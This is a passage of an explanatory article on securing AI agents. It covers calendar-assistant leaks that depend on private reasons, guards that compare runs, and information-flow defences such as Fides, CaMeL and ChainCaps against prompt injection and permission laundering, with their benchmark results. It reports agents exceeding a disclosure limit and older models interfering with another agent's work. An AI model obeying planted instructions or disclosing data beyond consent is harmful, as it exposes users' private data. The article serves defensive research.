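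But Pandey and colleagues don't report how the models judged two harmless runs side by side, so the last row doesn't show how often a paired check would raise false alarms. Two harmless runs would often differ too if the agent sometimes picks a slot at random.

Xu did measure both kinds of error, on a different task in which an assistant might reveal another customer's data. Given two runs and an explicit rule for comparing them, nine older models averaged 90 per cent balanced accuracy. When they had to imagine the second run, they did no better than chance. When a leak could also appear in an incidental detail of the reply, models that compared only the requested detail missed almost all of those leaks. Models told to object to any difference caught about 90 per cent but also flagged 76 per cent of harmless cases.

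The judges were reading examples that the researchers had written. To check that the problem also arises in working software, Pandey and colleagues built the scheduling assistant in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, with a guard that checked tool permissions, purpose labels, data origin and consent. The guard allowed all three steps in both runs, and the assistant offered slot 10 in one and slot 11 in the other. This confirms that a realistic guard can miss the pattern, but the test didn't measure how often agents produce it without such a set-up.

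### Do real agents break these rules?

Two further experiments tested the behaviour of agents themselves. In the first, an agent had a calendar task with a limit on how much it could disclose in total. Each disclosure was acceptable by itself, but together they could exceed Alice's consent. The researchers ran each combination of model and guard 60 times and counted the runs that went over the limit:

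| Guard | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the stated purpose | 20 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Counts what the agent has disclosed so far | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Checking each action made no measurable difference, because no single disclosure conflicted with the purpose. Counting the disclosures solved the problem, and the counting guard didn't block any of the 120 harmless control runs. This is good evidence for guards that keep a record of the run, but it comes from one small model on one task, and Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit even without a guard. The experiment also doesn't test the theorem, because exceeding a total is visible in one run, so a single-run guard could stop it.

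The second experiment, an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6, did test for disclosures that depend on private reasons. The researchers kept the free and busy times the same, changed only the reason for a busy slot and compared what the agent offered. They found no leak in 80 episodes. The agent also refused an injected instruction to forward a document in all ten attempts and stayed within a narrow limit on sharing in another ten. Because these samples are small, the results are statistically compatible with a leak rate of up to 3.7 per cent in the scheduling test and failure rates of up to 26 per cent in each of the other two.

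An early analysis of the scheduling test had reported a leak. But when the researchers read the agent's messages, they found that it had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word that happened to appear more often in one of them. A comparison of runs can therefore mislead if it measures a feature of the disclosure other than the one α is supposed to define.

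A larger scheduling benchmark partly supports the audit. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), five agents with separate private calendars had to agree on times for a series of meetings. Some busy slots had sensitive reasons, such as a medical appointment. None of the seven models tested, which again included Claude Sonnet 4.6, revealed such a reason in its messages, but the agents had been told to keep these details from people outside the appointment. The agents could still infer a good deal about when others were free and how inconvenient it was for them to reschedule. *CalBench* did not test whether the times an agent offered depended on the private reasons.

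All of these scheduling tests use invented calendars, so they can't show how common the problem is in ordinary use. Pandey and colleagues ran their judges in June 2026, and newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, have been released since. Behaviour can change considerably between generations. In one of Kanchi's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered with another agent's work in 100 episodes, whereas older models did so in nine out of ten. A newer model might also be better at judging paired runs, but no model could find a difference between two runs if given only one.

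### Guards that compare runs

According to Pandey and colleagues, a developer who wants to detect violations of the purpose rule has three choices: accept false alarms, test the agent offline with many different private reasons, or build a guard that compares runs while the agent works.

A guard of the third kind already exists for a different problem, prompt injection. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects it by running the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent makes nearly the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an instruction planted in the data, because the user's request had no effect on it. In tests with GPT-4o, *MELON* combined with an extra prompt let 0.32 per cent of attacks succeed, while the agent still completed about 69 per cent of its tasks under attack.

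*MELON* was not among the six guards in the survey, and it wouldn't catch the calendar leak, because it changes the request and keeps the private data the same. A guard for the purpose rule would have to keep the request the same, replace the interview with an ordinary meeting, and check whether the offer changed. The guard would also have to do this second run without sending real emails or changing real files.

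Some guards can avoid a second run by analysing the program as well as watching it, to work out what its other runs would look like. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (2019) shows that such a guard can detect violations of some rules that a guard watching only from outside could not. This is practical for some ordinary software, but nobody can yet analyse a language model's internal numbers in the same way to work out which actions it will offer later.

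### Keeping the reason away from the agent

Pandey et al. suggest preventing the violation instead of detecting it. If the part of the assistant that writes to colleagues never receives the reason Alice is busy, its offers cannot depend on that reason. The theorem concerns what a guard can detect, so it doesn't rule out restricting the information the agent receives.

The idea comes from a technique for ordinary programs called secure multi-execution, which Devriese and Piessens, in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, introduced in 2010. It runs one copy of a program for each level of secrecy. With two levels, Alice's assistant would work like this:

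1. The public copy receives her request and her free and busy times, with blanks in place of the reasons. Only this copy can write to her colleagues.
2. The private copy receives everything, including the reasons. It can write only to places that Alice alone can read.

Whatever the program does, an email to Bob can't reveal the interview, because the copy that wrote it never had that information. For a simple programming language, Devriese and Piessens also proved that if a program was already free of leaks, running it this way doesn't change the results of any run that finishes. So the method avoids false alarms, whereas a guard that watches only one run must raise some if it is to catch every leak. Their proof assumes that the program always does the same thing with the same inputs. A language model may not, so Alice's two copies could choose different slots to offer unless the private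 copy receives the public copy's choice.

Running two copies takes roughly twice the work, although they can run at the same time. The work grows much more when many people may each see different things, because each additional person doubles the number of possible combinations of readers. With Alice, Bob and Carol, there are eight. *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (2021) finds that this growth makes the method unmanageable in the worst case, and that a simple division into public and secret avoids it. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) proves that no method that treats the program as a black box can be secure, free of false alarms and efficient in every case.

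The other drawback is that the assistant is less helpful. The public copy can't leave Alice a break after her interview, because it has no information about the interview. She can get the break back by marking slot 10 as busy herself. The assistant may then take that into account, because she has chosen to share that the slot is busy.

Researchers have built several versions of this idea for agents, which differ in how strictly they withhold the information. In *AirGapAgent* (2024), a language model first selects the user details the task requires, and the agent that talks to outsiders receives only those. The design scored about 90 per cent on both usefulness and privacy, but its privacy depends on the first model choosing correctly. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) uses a trusted gateway that replaces sensitive values with reference numbers before the model sees them. *The LLMbda Calculus*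 (2026) provides a small programming language in which a developer can give each part of an agent a separate or emptied context. A machine-checked proof shows that every program in the language satisfies a form of noninterference, but it doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

All of these depend on someone deciding correctly what the agent may see. If Alice's calendar software labelled ordinary meetings "busy" and interviews "busy (private)", the public copy would receive the secret along with her free and busy times, and could offer slot 11 for the same reason as before.

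## Which designs stop authority from growing as tools are chained?

Narrow tokens didn't stop the translation tool described earlier from publishing a private report. Several recent designs attach restrictions to the data instead, so anything an agent derives from the report keeps the report's restrictions, no matter how many tools handle it.

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying failure "permission laundering", in which restricted data loses its restrictions as it passes through a series of permitted tool calls. In the paper's example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes both and emails the summary to a distribution list. Every call is permitted and nobody has attacked the agent, but the salaries still leave the company.

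### Labels that travel with the data

Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, puts two labels on every piece of data. One lists who may read it, and the other records whether it came from a trusted source. When an agent combines two items, the result keeps only the readers they have in common, and it counts as trusted only if both items do:

| | Who may read it | Source |
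|---|---|---|
| Project plan | Alice, Bob, Carol | Trusted |
| Customer's email | Alice, Bob, Dave | Untrusted |
| Summary of both | Alice, Bob | Untrusted |

Fides checks these labels before each tool call. A call with real consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to make it rests on trusted data. A call that sends data may go ahead only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. Under the second rule, a planted instruction can still influence the agent, but it can't make the agent send data to anyone who wasn't already allowed to read it.

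Because a model's output inherits the labels of everything it has read, a single untrusted email would stop the agent from paying a bill or booking a meeting. Fides therefore keeps such text away from the model that chooses the tools. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to check her three latest emails for a meeting request and put any meeting in her calendar:

1. The assistant fetches the emails. Fides stores their text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
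2. The main model asks a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, whether the emails contain a meeting request. The answer must be yes or no.
3. The main model reads the answer.
4. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The main model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

An attacker can still make the quarantined model produce wrong output, so Alice might end up with a false meeting in her calendar. But a planted instruction to forward her mailbox has no effect, because only a yes or no reaches the model that chooses the tools. The policy needs an exception for that one untrusted bit.

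Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks, such as managing email and booking travel, and a set of planted attacks. With GPT-4o and no label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks on, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or Fides, once the researchers had corrected cases that the benchmark misjudged. What separated the two was how many tasks they completed when nobody attacked:

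| Share of tasks completed | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| Fides with label checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Averaged over the four settings, Fides completed about 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary agent with the same checks, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. It did worse on travel, where hiding untrusted text brought little benefit because the policy let agents use many tools after reading it, and where GPT-4o sometimes mishandled the variables. Many of the banking failures were by design, because those tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are meant to prevent.

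The perfect security score depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a real office doesn't know in advance which types of data attacks will use. They also used an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, though they acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely.

### Planning before reading

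Also in 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this separation further with CaMeL, in which the model that plans the task never reads outside data at all. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. A "privileged" model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the address, send the reminder.
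2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A quarantined model without tools extracts the address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, which a stranger may have written.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve it.

Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, and the CaMeL paper identified a gap in it. Planted text can't change the plan, but it can change the address that the quarantined model extracts, so the agent would follow the plan correctly and still send the message to the attacker. CaMeL's last two steps close this gap by tracking where each value came from.

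CaMeL's designers wrote in 2025 that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests support the claim about security but show a large loss of usefulness. When Ma and Schmid ran an adapted version, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there were no attacks. In *CaMeLoT* (2026), Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues ran the same 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent completed 49, CaMeL's policies blocked 26, and the other 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. Nikolaou and colleagues expect a stronger planning model to produce fewer failed plans, but it wouldn't necessarily help with the blocked tasks.

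AgentDojo may also favour designs that plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. The paper introduced 60 tasks that all require this, with helpful instructions in the outside data, such as a checkout page that tells the user to log in first. On these tasks, CaMeL was among the defences whose usefulness dropped severely. Planning is harder still when the agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planner has to prepare for many possible states of the machine. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), one adaptation's plans for such tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

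Copying only part of CaMeL's design may not protect much. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a check on shell commands that kept CaMeL's principle of deriving the rules from the user's request alone, but left out the interpreter and the quarantined model. Attacks succeeded about as often as before. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation.

CaMeL also checks each call when it happens, so it has no natural way to require a later action. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, an agent that handles security alerts opens an incident ticket and never closes it. Their extension checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It caught all seven unsafe plans they had written, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They expected this result because they had designed the tests to go beyond CaMeL's rules.

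### Sink budgets

A sink is a place where data has an outside effect, such as an email, a file or a web request. ChainCaps gives every value a "budget", which is the set of sinks it may still reach. Each entry names an operation and a scope, such as "write files in the reports folder". Permission for a folder includes its subfolders.

The system is a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers, so neither has to change. For each tool, someone writes a manifest that lists what the tool reads, what it can affect and what its output may be used for. The proxy then applies two rules.

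The transfer rule sets the budgets. A value that enters from a source o, such as a file or a database, receives a starting budget, Init(o). When tool t turns inputs x₁, …, xₖ into an output y, the output receives

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

where Pass(t) is the widest budget that the manifest allows for anything the tool produces. The output may therefore reach a sink only if all the inputs may reach it and the manifest allows it.

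The sink rule uses the budgets. Before a call with an outside effect, the proxy works out from the tool t and the call's arguments a which sink the call needs, Req(t, a). It allows the call only if

Req(t, a) ∈ B(x) for every value x that contributed to the arguments.

Suppose the salary data may appear on Alice's screen but go nowhere else, while public news may also go out in a web request. If the summarizing tool's manifest allows both uses, the budgets are:

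| Value | Display to Alice | Send in a web request |
|---|---|---|
| Salary data | yes | no |
| Public news | yes | yes |
| Summary of both | yes | no |

Alice can read the summary, but the proxy blocks any attempt to send it. The agent could still send a summary of the news alone, as long as the salary data had not entered its context.

That condition is necessary because the proxy can't detect which parts of the context the model used when it wrote something. ChainCaps keeps one budget for the whole context, intersects it with the budget of each value the model reads, and applies the result to everything the model writes afterwards. In a test on recorded runs, removing this precaution lowered the share of attacks blocked by 7 percentage points.

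Jiang and colleagues prove a property they call non-amplification. If ChainCaps allows a call without a special exception, then the starting budget of every source that contributed to the call already included the sink. The proof follows a value from its source:

1. A value that comes straight from a source has exactly that source's starting budget.
2. Each later step only intersects budgets, so it can remove sinks but never add one.
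3. The budget of a derived value therefore lies inside the starting budget of every source behind it.
4. The sink rule allows a call only if the sink is in the budgets of all the values used, so the sink was in all of those starting budgets too.

The number and order of the tools make no difference, so nobody has to check every possible sequence. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the starting budgets are sensible. If an operator mistakenly allows the salary file to be emailed out, the salaries can still leak even though the theorem holds.

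Jiang and colleagues prefer budgets to a single scale of secrecy because m kinds of sink allow 2ᵐ combinations. A salary list may be fit to show on a screen but not to email, while a draft press release may be emailed to one agency but not posted on a website, so neither is simply "more secret" than the other. This argues only against a single scale, since labels can also be sets. Fides, for example, uses lists of readers and intersects them, as is done with budgets.

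### What ChainCaps blocked and what it missed

The main test had 82 tasks, of which 56 were attacks of 12 kinds and 26 were harmless. Five models attempted each task three times with ChainCaps and three times without:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | With ChainCaps | Harmless tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
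| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0% | 96% |

The protection worked for models from three companies, as expected, since the proxy's rules don't depend on the model. The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds per call. The researchers chose tasks that focus on dangerous combinations, so the second column isn't an estimate of how often agents leak data in ordinary use.

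Jiang and colleagues also replayed recorded runs through ChainCaps and through stand-ins for other defences. On the GPT-5.1 runs, ChainCaps blocked 59.5 per cent of attacks and the stand-in for Fides blocked 16.1 per cent. But the stand-in placed each value on a single scale of secrecy, without the reader lists and hidden variables that the real Fides uses. The result is evidence that sets of destinations work better than a single scale, but it doesn't show that ChainCaps is better than Fides, and they don't claim that it does.

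### Checking the tools in advance

Two systems from July 2026 also check tools before an agent starts work. The Dynamic Security Control Compositor, which Schneider and colleagues built at Microsoft, combines the written policies of all the tools in a session into one policy. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) examines what each tool does before admitting it, then applies explicit rules to sequences of calls.

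| | Dynamic Security Control Compositor | ToolGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | The sensitivity level, destinations and network zones in each tool's policy, then the sensitivity of the data the agent opens | Each tool's description, behaviour and source code, then the task's permissions and the order of actions |
| When | Before the session, then before each call | Before admitting a tool, then before each call |
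| Measured result | Blocked 79.2% of pairs of policies by default, or 42.5% in a looser mode | Judged 88% of 16 tools correctly at best, and all 20 test scenarios |

The Compositor takes the strictest value of every setting. If one tool handles confidential data, the whole session counts as confidential, and if one tool's data must stay inside the company, no tool in the session may send anything out. Adding a tool can therefore never loosen the restrictions. The Compositor examines the whole set of tools because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. If three tools may run in network zones A and B, B and C, and A and C respectively, each pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

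By default, every tool needs clearance for the most sensitive data in the session, so only tools at the same level can work together. The looser mode lets a tool handle data above its own level as long as nothing sensitive leaves the company. Schneider and colleagues tried all combinations of 16 policies, which covered 32 tools:

| | Pairs that the Compositor blocked | Groups of three that it blocked |
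|---|---|---|
| Default mode | 95 of 120 | 535 of 560 |
| Looser mode | 51 of 120 | 339 of 560 |

These figures measure how strict the system is, not how many attacks it would stop or how many useful tasks would remain possible. In both modes, the email tool was incompatible with every tool under another policy, so an agent that could send email could not fetch a public web page in the same session.

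ToolGuardian bases its second stage on the task. In one scenario, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Both tools are harmless and the task permits both actions, but ToolGuardian blocks the sequence. One of its rules forbids an outside update after a sensitive read unless someone has written an exception. The rule depends on the order of the actions, so it would block the update even if the update contained nothing from the database.

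Ravindran and Deochake tested the effect of such rules by removing them from a hand-coded version of their policy. Without them, its decisions were still correct in all 12 single-step scenarios, but in only 4 of the 8 multi-step ones. This is direct evidence that checking steps separately isn't enough. However, they designed the scenarios and the rules together, so the perfect score with all the rules in place is little evidence of how the policy would handle unfamiliar cases.

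### When limits only ever tighten

An intersection can only lose members, so an agent's options shrink as it works. If Alice's assistant opens the salary file in the morning, ChainCaps may block it from emailing a lunch invitation that afternoon in the same session. In the Compositor, once an agent has read the salary data, it can't upload anything, even public prices, and trying to do so ends the session.

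Intersection is also too strict for some results that are less sensitive than their sources. The average salary of 5,000 employees reveals almost nothing about any one of them, but intersection gives it the same budget as the full list.

The harmless tasks in the main ChainCaps test rarely ran into this problem. On a separate set of harder harmless tasks, ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45 per cent. Resetting the context's budget at the start of each task reduced this to 20 per cent. Schneider and colleagues similarly suggest dividing long jobs into smaller sessions. Both remedies assume that restricted data keeps its label if it passes from one session to the next. If the first session saves a summary of the salaries in an ordinary file and the second treats that file as public, the file works as Bob's notice file did.

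Fides reduces the problem in another way, because text that stays in a variable never restricts the context. But Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data in their experiments, not for confidential data, so the results don't show how well this would work for the salary file.

Schneider and colleagues defend strictness on the grounds that leaked confidential data can't be recovered, whereas if the Compositor blocks a legitimate combination, it reports which rule was responsible and somebody can correct the policy. This is a good reason to lean towards blocking. But people who can't get their work done may turn a guard off or write broad exceptions, so the protection also depends on how they respond to being blocked.

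### Who may loosen a limit?

All these systems need some form of declassification, the deliberate and authorized release of restricted information, because people sometimes have a good reason to share it, such as sending the average salary to the board. ChainCaps does this with signed tokens that each work once, for one request to a sink and for data with one history, so an agent can't reuse a token to send something else. In a test by people trying to defeat the system, all 14 attacks failed, including attempts to abuse these tokens.

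A signature proves that someone approved the release, but not that they thought about it. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, and a request to release "summary 14" may be harder to judge than a command. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that user fatigue is a problem and that people have to write and maintain its policies. Willison welcomed the design but was nervous about this part, and wrote that after two decades in application security he still struggles to think through such policies.

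*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that these designs are valuable even if people or models still make some decisions. The system can give them a narrow question, such as whether Bob's new address is correct, instead of a page of text that an attacker may have written. A tired person may still answer wrongly, but has less to read and fewer ways to be misled.

Fides can also release small amounts of information automatically. Its labels can record a value's type, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer from a source whose full text it would reject. This works well against planted instructions, which don't fit in one bit, but less well for secrets, because a single yes or no can reveal whether Alice has a job interview. Several such answers can also add up to a longer message.

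### Wrong manifests and invisible flows

The rules in ChainCaps are only as good as the manifests they rely on. Jiang and colleagues compared three levels of care in writing them:

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| By experts | 100% | 100% |
| With a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The naive manifests let most attacks through and blocked half of the ordinary work. The percentages match 11, 10 and 3 attacks out of 11, so the comparison may have been small. It still suggests that a company could install a correct proxy and get little protection from it. The checklist result is encouraging because it came close to the experts' result.

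Jiang and colleagues call manifest quality the main obstacle to using ChainCaps. They provide a program that checks manifests for common mistakes, such as a scope that covers everything, and propose generating manifests automatically from a tool's documentation and behaviour. If a tool has no manifest, the proxy uses keywords to predict whether it is a sink. In their study, this method found every sink but also flagged many tools that were not sinks.

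Schneider and colleagues would have a tool's developers write its policy, because they know best what it does. Developers also have an incentive to make the policy permissive, so a central security team would set minimum restrictions and audit the results.

Neither approach deals with a developer who lies about what a tool does. The ToolGuardian test included eight malicious copies of real tools, with the original descriptions unchanged. When the system used only the descriptions, its rules rejected five of the eight malicious tools, but also five of the eight harmless ones. After the tools were run in a test environment, it rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones, though it restricted all the harmless ones. When it also used the source code, it rejected seven malicious tools, but also two harmless ones with powerful functions. Test runs can also miss behaviour that only appears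 under conditions the test didn't create.

Even with correct manifests, a proxy can only control data that passes through it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded against ChainCaps involved planted instructions or a command line. An agent might write the salaries into a script and run it later, or pass them from one program to another inside a single shell command, and the proxy can't monitor the steps in between. ChainCaps also doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices, a leak that may only be visible when someone compares two runs.

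Jiang and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to data that moves openly between tools under trusted manifests. For the command line, they suggest combining the proxy with checks in the operating system or on the network. A sandbox that blocks all network access would stop the script from sending the salaries, but one that allows some servers might not, because it doesn't have the proxy's labels.

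## How can an agent's permissions be specified so that the promise can be checked?

A guard can only enforce what somebody has written down, and ordinary descriptions of an agent's permissions leave a lot out. Suppose Alice connects an assistant to her team's chat channel and to a shared folder of launch plans, with the setting "the assistant has read access to the folder". Bob asks about the budget in the channel, and the assistant posts a figure from a file that Alice and Bob may open but Carol, who is also in the channel, may not. One engineer could argue that the assistant kept the promise because it only read the folder, and another that read access never included showing the contents to Carol. If two people with a complete record of the run can disagree about whether the promise was kept, nobody can test it or prove that a system keeps it.

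### A promise in six parts

A checkable version has to settle at least six things:

| Part | What Alice's promise could state |
|---|---|
| Authority | The assistant reads with Alice's rights and uses nobody else's |
| Data | It may read files in the launch folder, including ones added later, but nothing in the "Contracts" subfolder |
| Recipients | It may post something derived from a file only if everyone who can read the post may also open the file |
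| Purpose | It uses the files only to answer channel members' questions about the launch |
| Expiry | Its access ends at midnight on 31 December |
| Revocation | If Alice withdraws access, it starts no new read or post after one minute and deletes its saved copies within a day; existing posts stay |

Alice could reasonably choose differently in any row, as long as each choice gives a tester something to look for. Large services would routinely break a promise that access ends immediately, rather than within one minute, because they need time to spread a change to their lists. Under any version, Bob may still remember what he read before he lost access.

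The recipients rule needs the most care. If F(m) is the set of files that contributed to a post m, V(m) is everyone who can read the post, and R(f) is everyone who may open file f, the rule is:

V(m) ⊆ R(f) for every f in F(m)

Alice still has to decide whether V(m) includes people who join later. If it covers only the members at the time of posting, the assistant can check it, but a newcomer like Dave could still find the figure. If it also covers later readers, the assistant's promise depends on whom the channel admits in future, which the assistant doesn't control.

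### What each component relies on

Assume-guarantee reasoning deals with this kind of dependence. The developers of each component state what it relies on other components to do, and what it ensures as long as they do it. Secure Computing Corporation's *DTOS Composability Study* (1997), a report on verifying systems one component at a time, describes a component partly by the steps it may take and the steps it can tolerate from others. In one example, a component protects data with a lock and relies on other components to change the data only when the lock is clear.

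If Gᵢ is the set of steps that component i may take, and Rᵢ the set of steps by others that it tolerates, the components fit together when

Gᵢ ⊆ Rⱼ for every two different components i and j.

An engineer who replaces one component then has to check the new component's steps against the other components' assumptions, but doesn't have to redo the other components' proofs. The method works for promises where a single run is enough to show a violation. It doesn't cover the purpose row, which, like the calendar example, may require comparing two runs.

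For Alice's assistant, the statements could look like this:

| Component | Relies on | Ensures |
|---|---|---|
| Folder service | Owners keep each file's list of readers correct | It reports the current readers of each file |
| Channel | Administrators approve each new member | Only members see posts, and newcomers see only posts made after they joined |
| Assistant | Both lists are current, and posts reach nobody outside the member list | It posts only what every member may open |

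Now suppose the company adds a daily digest that emails each channel's posts to the whole department:

1. Bob asks about the travel budget.
2. The assistant confirms that Alice, Bob and Carol may all open the file, and posts the figure.
3. At five o'clock the digest emails the post to Dave, who may not open the file.

The assistant checked the right list, and the digest does what its designers intended. But the digest adds a new step to the channel, sending a post to a non-member, which the assistant's developers had assumed would never happen. Someone who compares the digest's design with the table can find the conflict before either feature runs. The company could count everyone who receives the digest as a reader of the channel, which would make the assistant refuse more questions, or leave the assistant's posts out of the digest.

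Two proofs can be worthless together if each assumes what the other concludes. Suppose the assistant posts only text that the channel has marked "cleared", and the channel clears any text that the assistant has posted. One team proves that the assistant posts only safe text if the channel clears only safe text. The other team proves that the channel clears only safe text if the assistant posts only safe text. Both statements are still true if a salary list has been cleared and posted, so together they don't rule out that leak.

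The argument becomes valid once it takes time into account. Each team has to prove that its component will behave safely at the next step if the other has behaved safely up to now, and both components must start in a safe state. A first violation is then impossible, because both components would have behaved safely until that point, and the proofs guarantee that they also behave safely at the next step. This works for promises that something bad will never happen, but it can fail for promises that something good will eventually happen. Suppose the folder service promises to reply once the assistant confirms, and the assistant promises to confirm once the folder service replies. Both can keep their promises while waiting forever.

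### Permissions on resources

Some existing systems can enforce parts of Alice's promise. In the framework that Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, published in March, a permission pairs a set of resources with an action. "Year(2026)::Month(June), read" lets an agent read the June entries in a calendar. Resources form a tree, so permission for a year covers all its months. Before each call, AC4A does the following:

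1. It runs a function, written by the application's developers, that translates the call into the permissions it needs.
2. It subtracts from the needed resources whatever the user has already granted for the same action.
3. If nothing remains, it allows the call. Otherwise it blocks the call and can show the user what is missing.

In a demonstration of AC4A, an agent with permission to read the June calendar could not read July or create an event on 29 June. Later it received permission to book one specific flight, but still could not read the user's credit card. The same permissions apply when an agent works through a web browser, where AC4A hides the parts of a page that the agent is not allowed to see.

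The subtraction must never understate what is missing. If it overstates what is missing, the check only blocks some calls that it should allow. Sharma and Grossman write that the check is sound as long as the subtraction never returns resources outside the original need. That condition is too weak, because a subtraction that always returned nothing would meet it and allow every call.

AC4A guarantees only that it correctly enforces the permissions it receives. It relies on developers' functions to translate each call into the permissions it needs, so if a function returns only January for a call that reads until mid-February, the agent gets the extra weeks. On web pages, anything the mapping leaves out stays visible. Permissions also last until somebody removes them, so if a user lets an agent change one event, the agent can later delete another event on the same day. An agent that may see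 only this week's calendar can also infer next week's meetings from events marked "weekly".

AC4A could enforce most of the data row for Alice, though awkwardly. Permission for a folder covers everything inside it, so she would normally have to grant access separately to each subfolder except "Contracts". AC4A could also control whether the assistant may post in the channel, but not which files a post may draw on.

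### Chains of delegation

The authority row depends on who delegated what to whom. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add agents to permission systems like Google's Zanzibar, which store permissions as relations between people and objects. Their rule for who may view a file f is

View(f) = People(f) ∪ (InScope(f) ∩ Delegated(f)).

People(f) contains the people who could already view the file, so their access doesn't change. InScope(f) contains agents with an active session in a project or department that covers the file. Delegated(f) contains agents linked by a chain of delegations to someone who may view the file. An agent can view the file only if it is in both InScope(f) and Delegated(f).

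For example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent starts a session in the engineering department. It can then view an engineering folder that Bob can view. When the hour or the session ends, the agent is no longer in one of the sets, so the next check fails. Including agents makes checks somewhat slower, but the median check time stayed under 7 milliseconds even in the largest test, which had about 786,000 stored relations.

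Ibrahim and Li prove that the system grants an agent a permission only if a person holds that permission, a valid chain of delegations runs from that person to the agent, and a session is active in a suitable scope. Revocation follows because the agent loses access once no person meets all three conditions.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent is working for this person. In the published rules, a session identifies its agent but not its user. If Alice and Carol both delegate to the same assistant, and only Alice may open the budget, the assistant can open it while working for Carol. Hardy's compiler had the same problem because its authority also came from two sources. Giving each user a separate agent identity would avoid this problem.

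The theorem also doesn't require authority to narrow with each delegation. In one of the paper's examples, Alice's planning agent lets one helper read documents and another change code, so an instruction planted in a document can't make the reading helper change the code. That protection comes from the limits chosen for each helper. Ibrahim and Li want each delegation to be narrower than the last, but they let each organization define "narrower" and leave a formal treatment to future work. With macaroons, by contrast, a holder can add restrictions but not remove them.

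### What a solver can prove about a policy

Amazon's open-source language Cedar makes it possible to prove some properties of a policy for every possible request. A Cedar policy is a set of "permit" and "forbid" rules, and it allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, who describe the language in *Cedar* (2024), left out general loops so that a program can translate any policy into a logical formula that a solver can decide. The analysis determines which requests a fixed set of rules permits. This is a narrower problem than the one Harrison and colleagues proved undecidable, which is whether a right can leak when commands keep changing the access table. In Cutler and colleagues' examples, an answer took 75 milliseconds on average.

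Write sem(P) for the set of requests that policy P permits, and D for all requests by Alice's assistant. Let C, the "ceiling", contain only requests to read a file in the launch folder, outside "Contracts", before the end of the year. The data and expiry rows then become one property:

sem(P) ∩ D ⊆ C

The solver searches for a request by the assistant that P permits but C does not contain. If it finds one, it returns it as a counterexample, such as the assistant reading a contract on 3 January. If none exists, the property holds for every possible request, whereas a test suite covers only the requests that somebody thought of. A policy that permits nothing would pass this check, so the specification also needs a "floor" L, a set of requests that the policy must permit: L ⊆ sem(P).

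Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses Cedar to check agents' tool calls. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of an edit that looks stricter than it is. A rule allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Somebody then limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old rule denied. Cedar's analysis compares the two versions and reports that the new one is more permissive.

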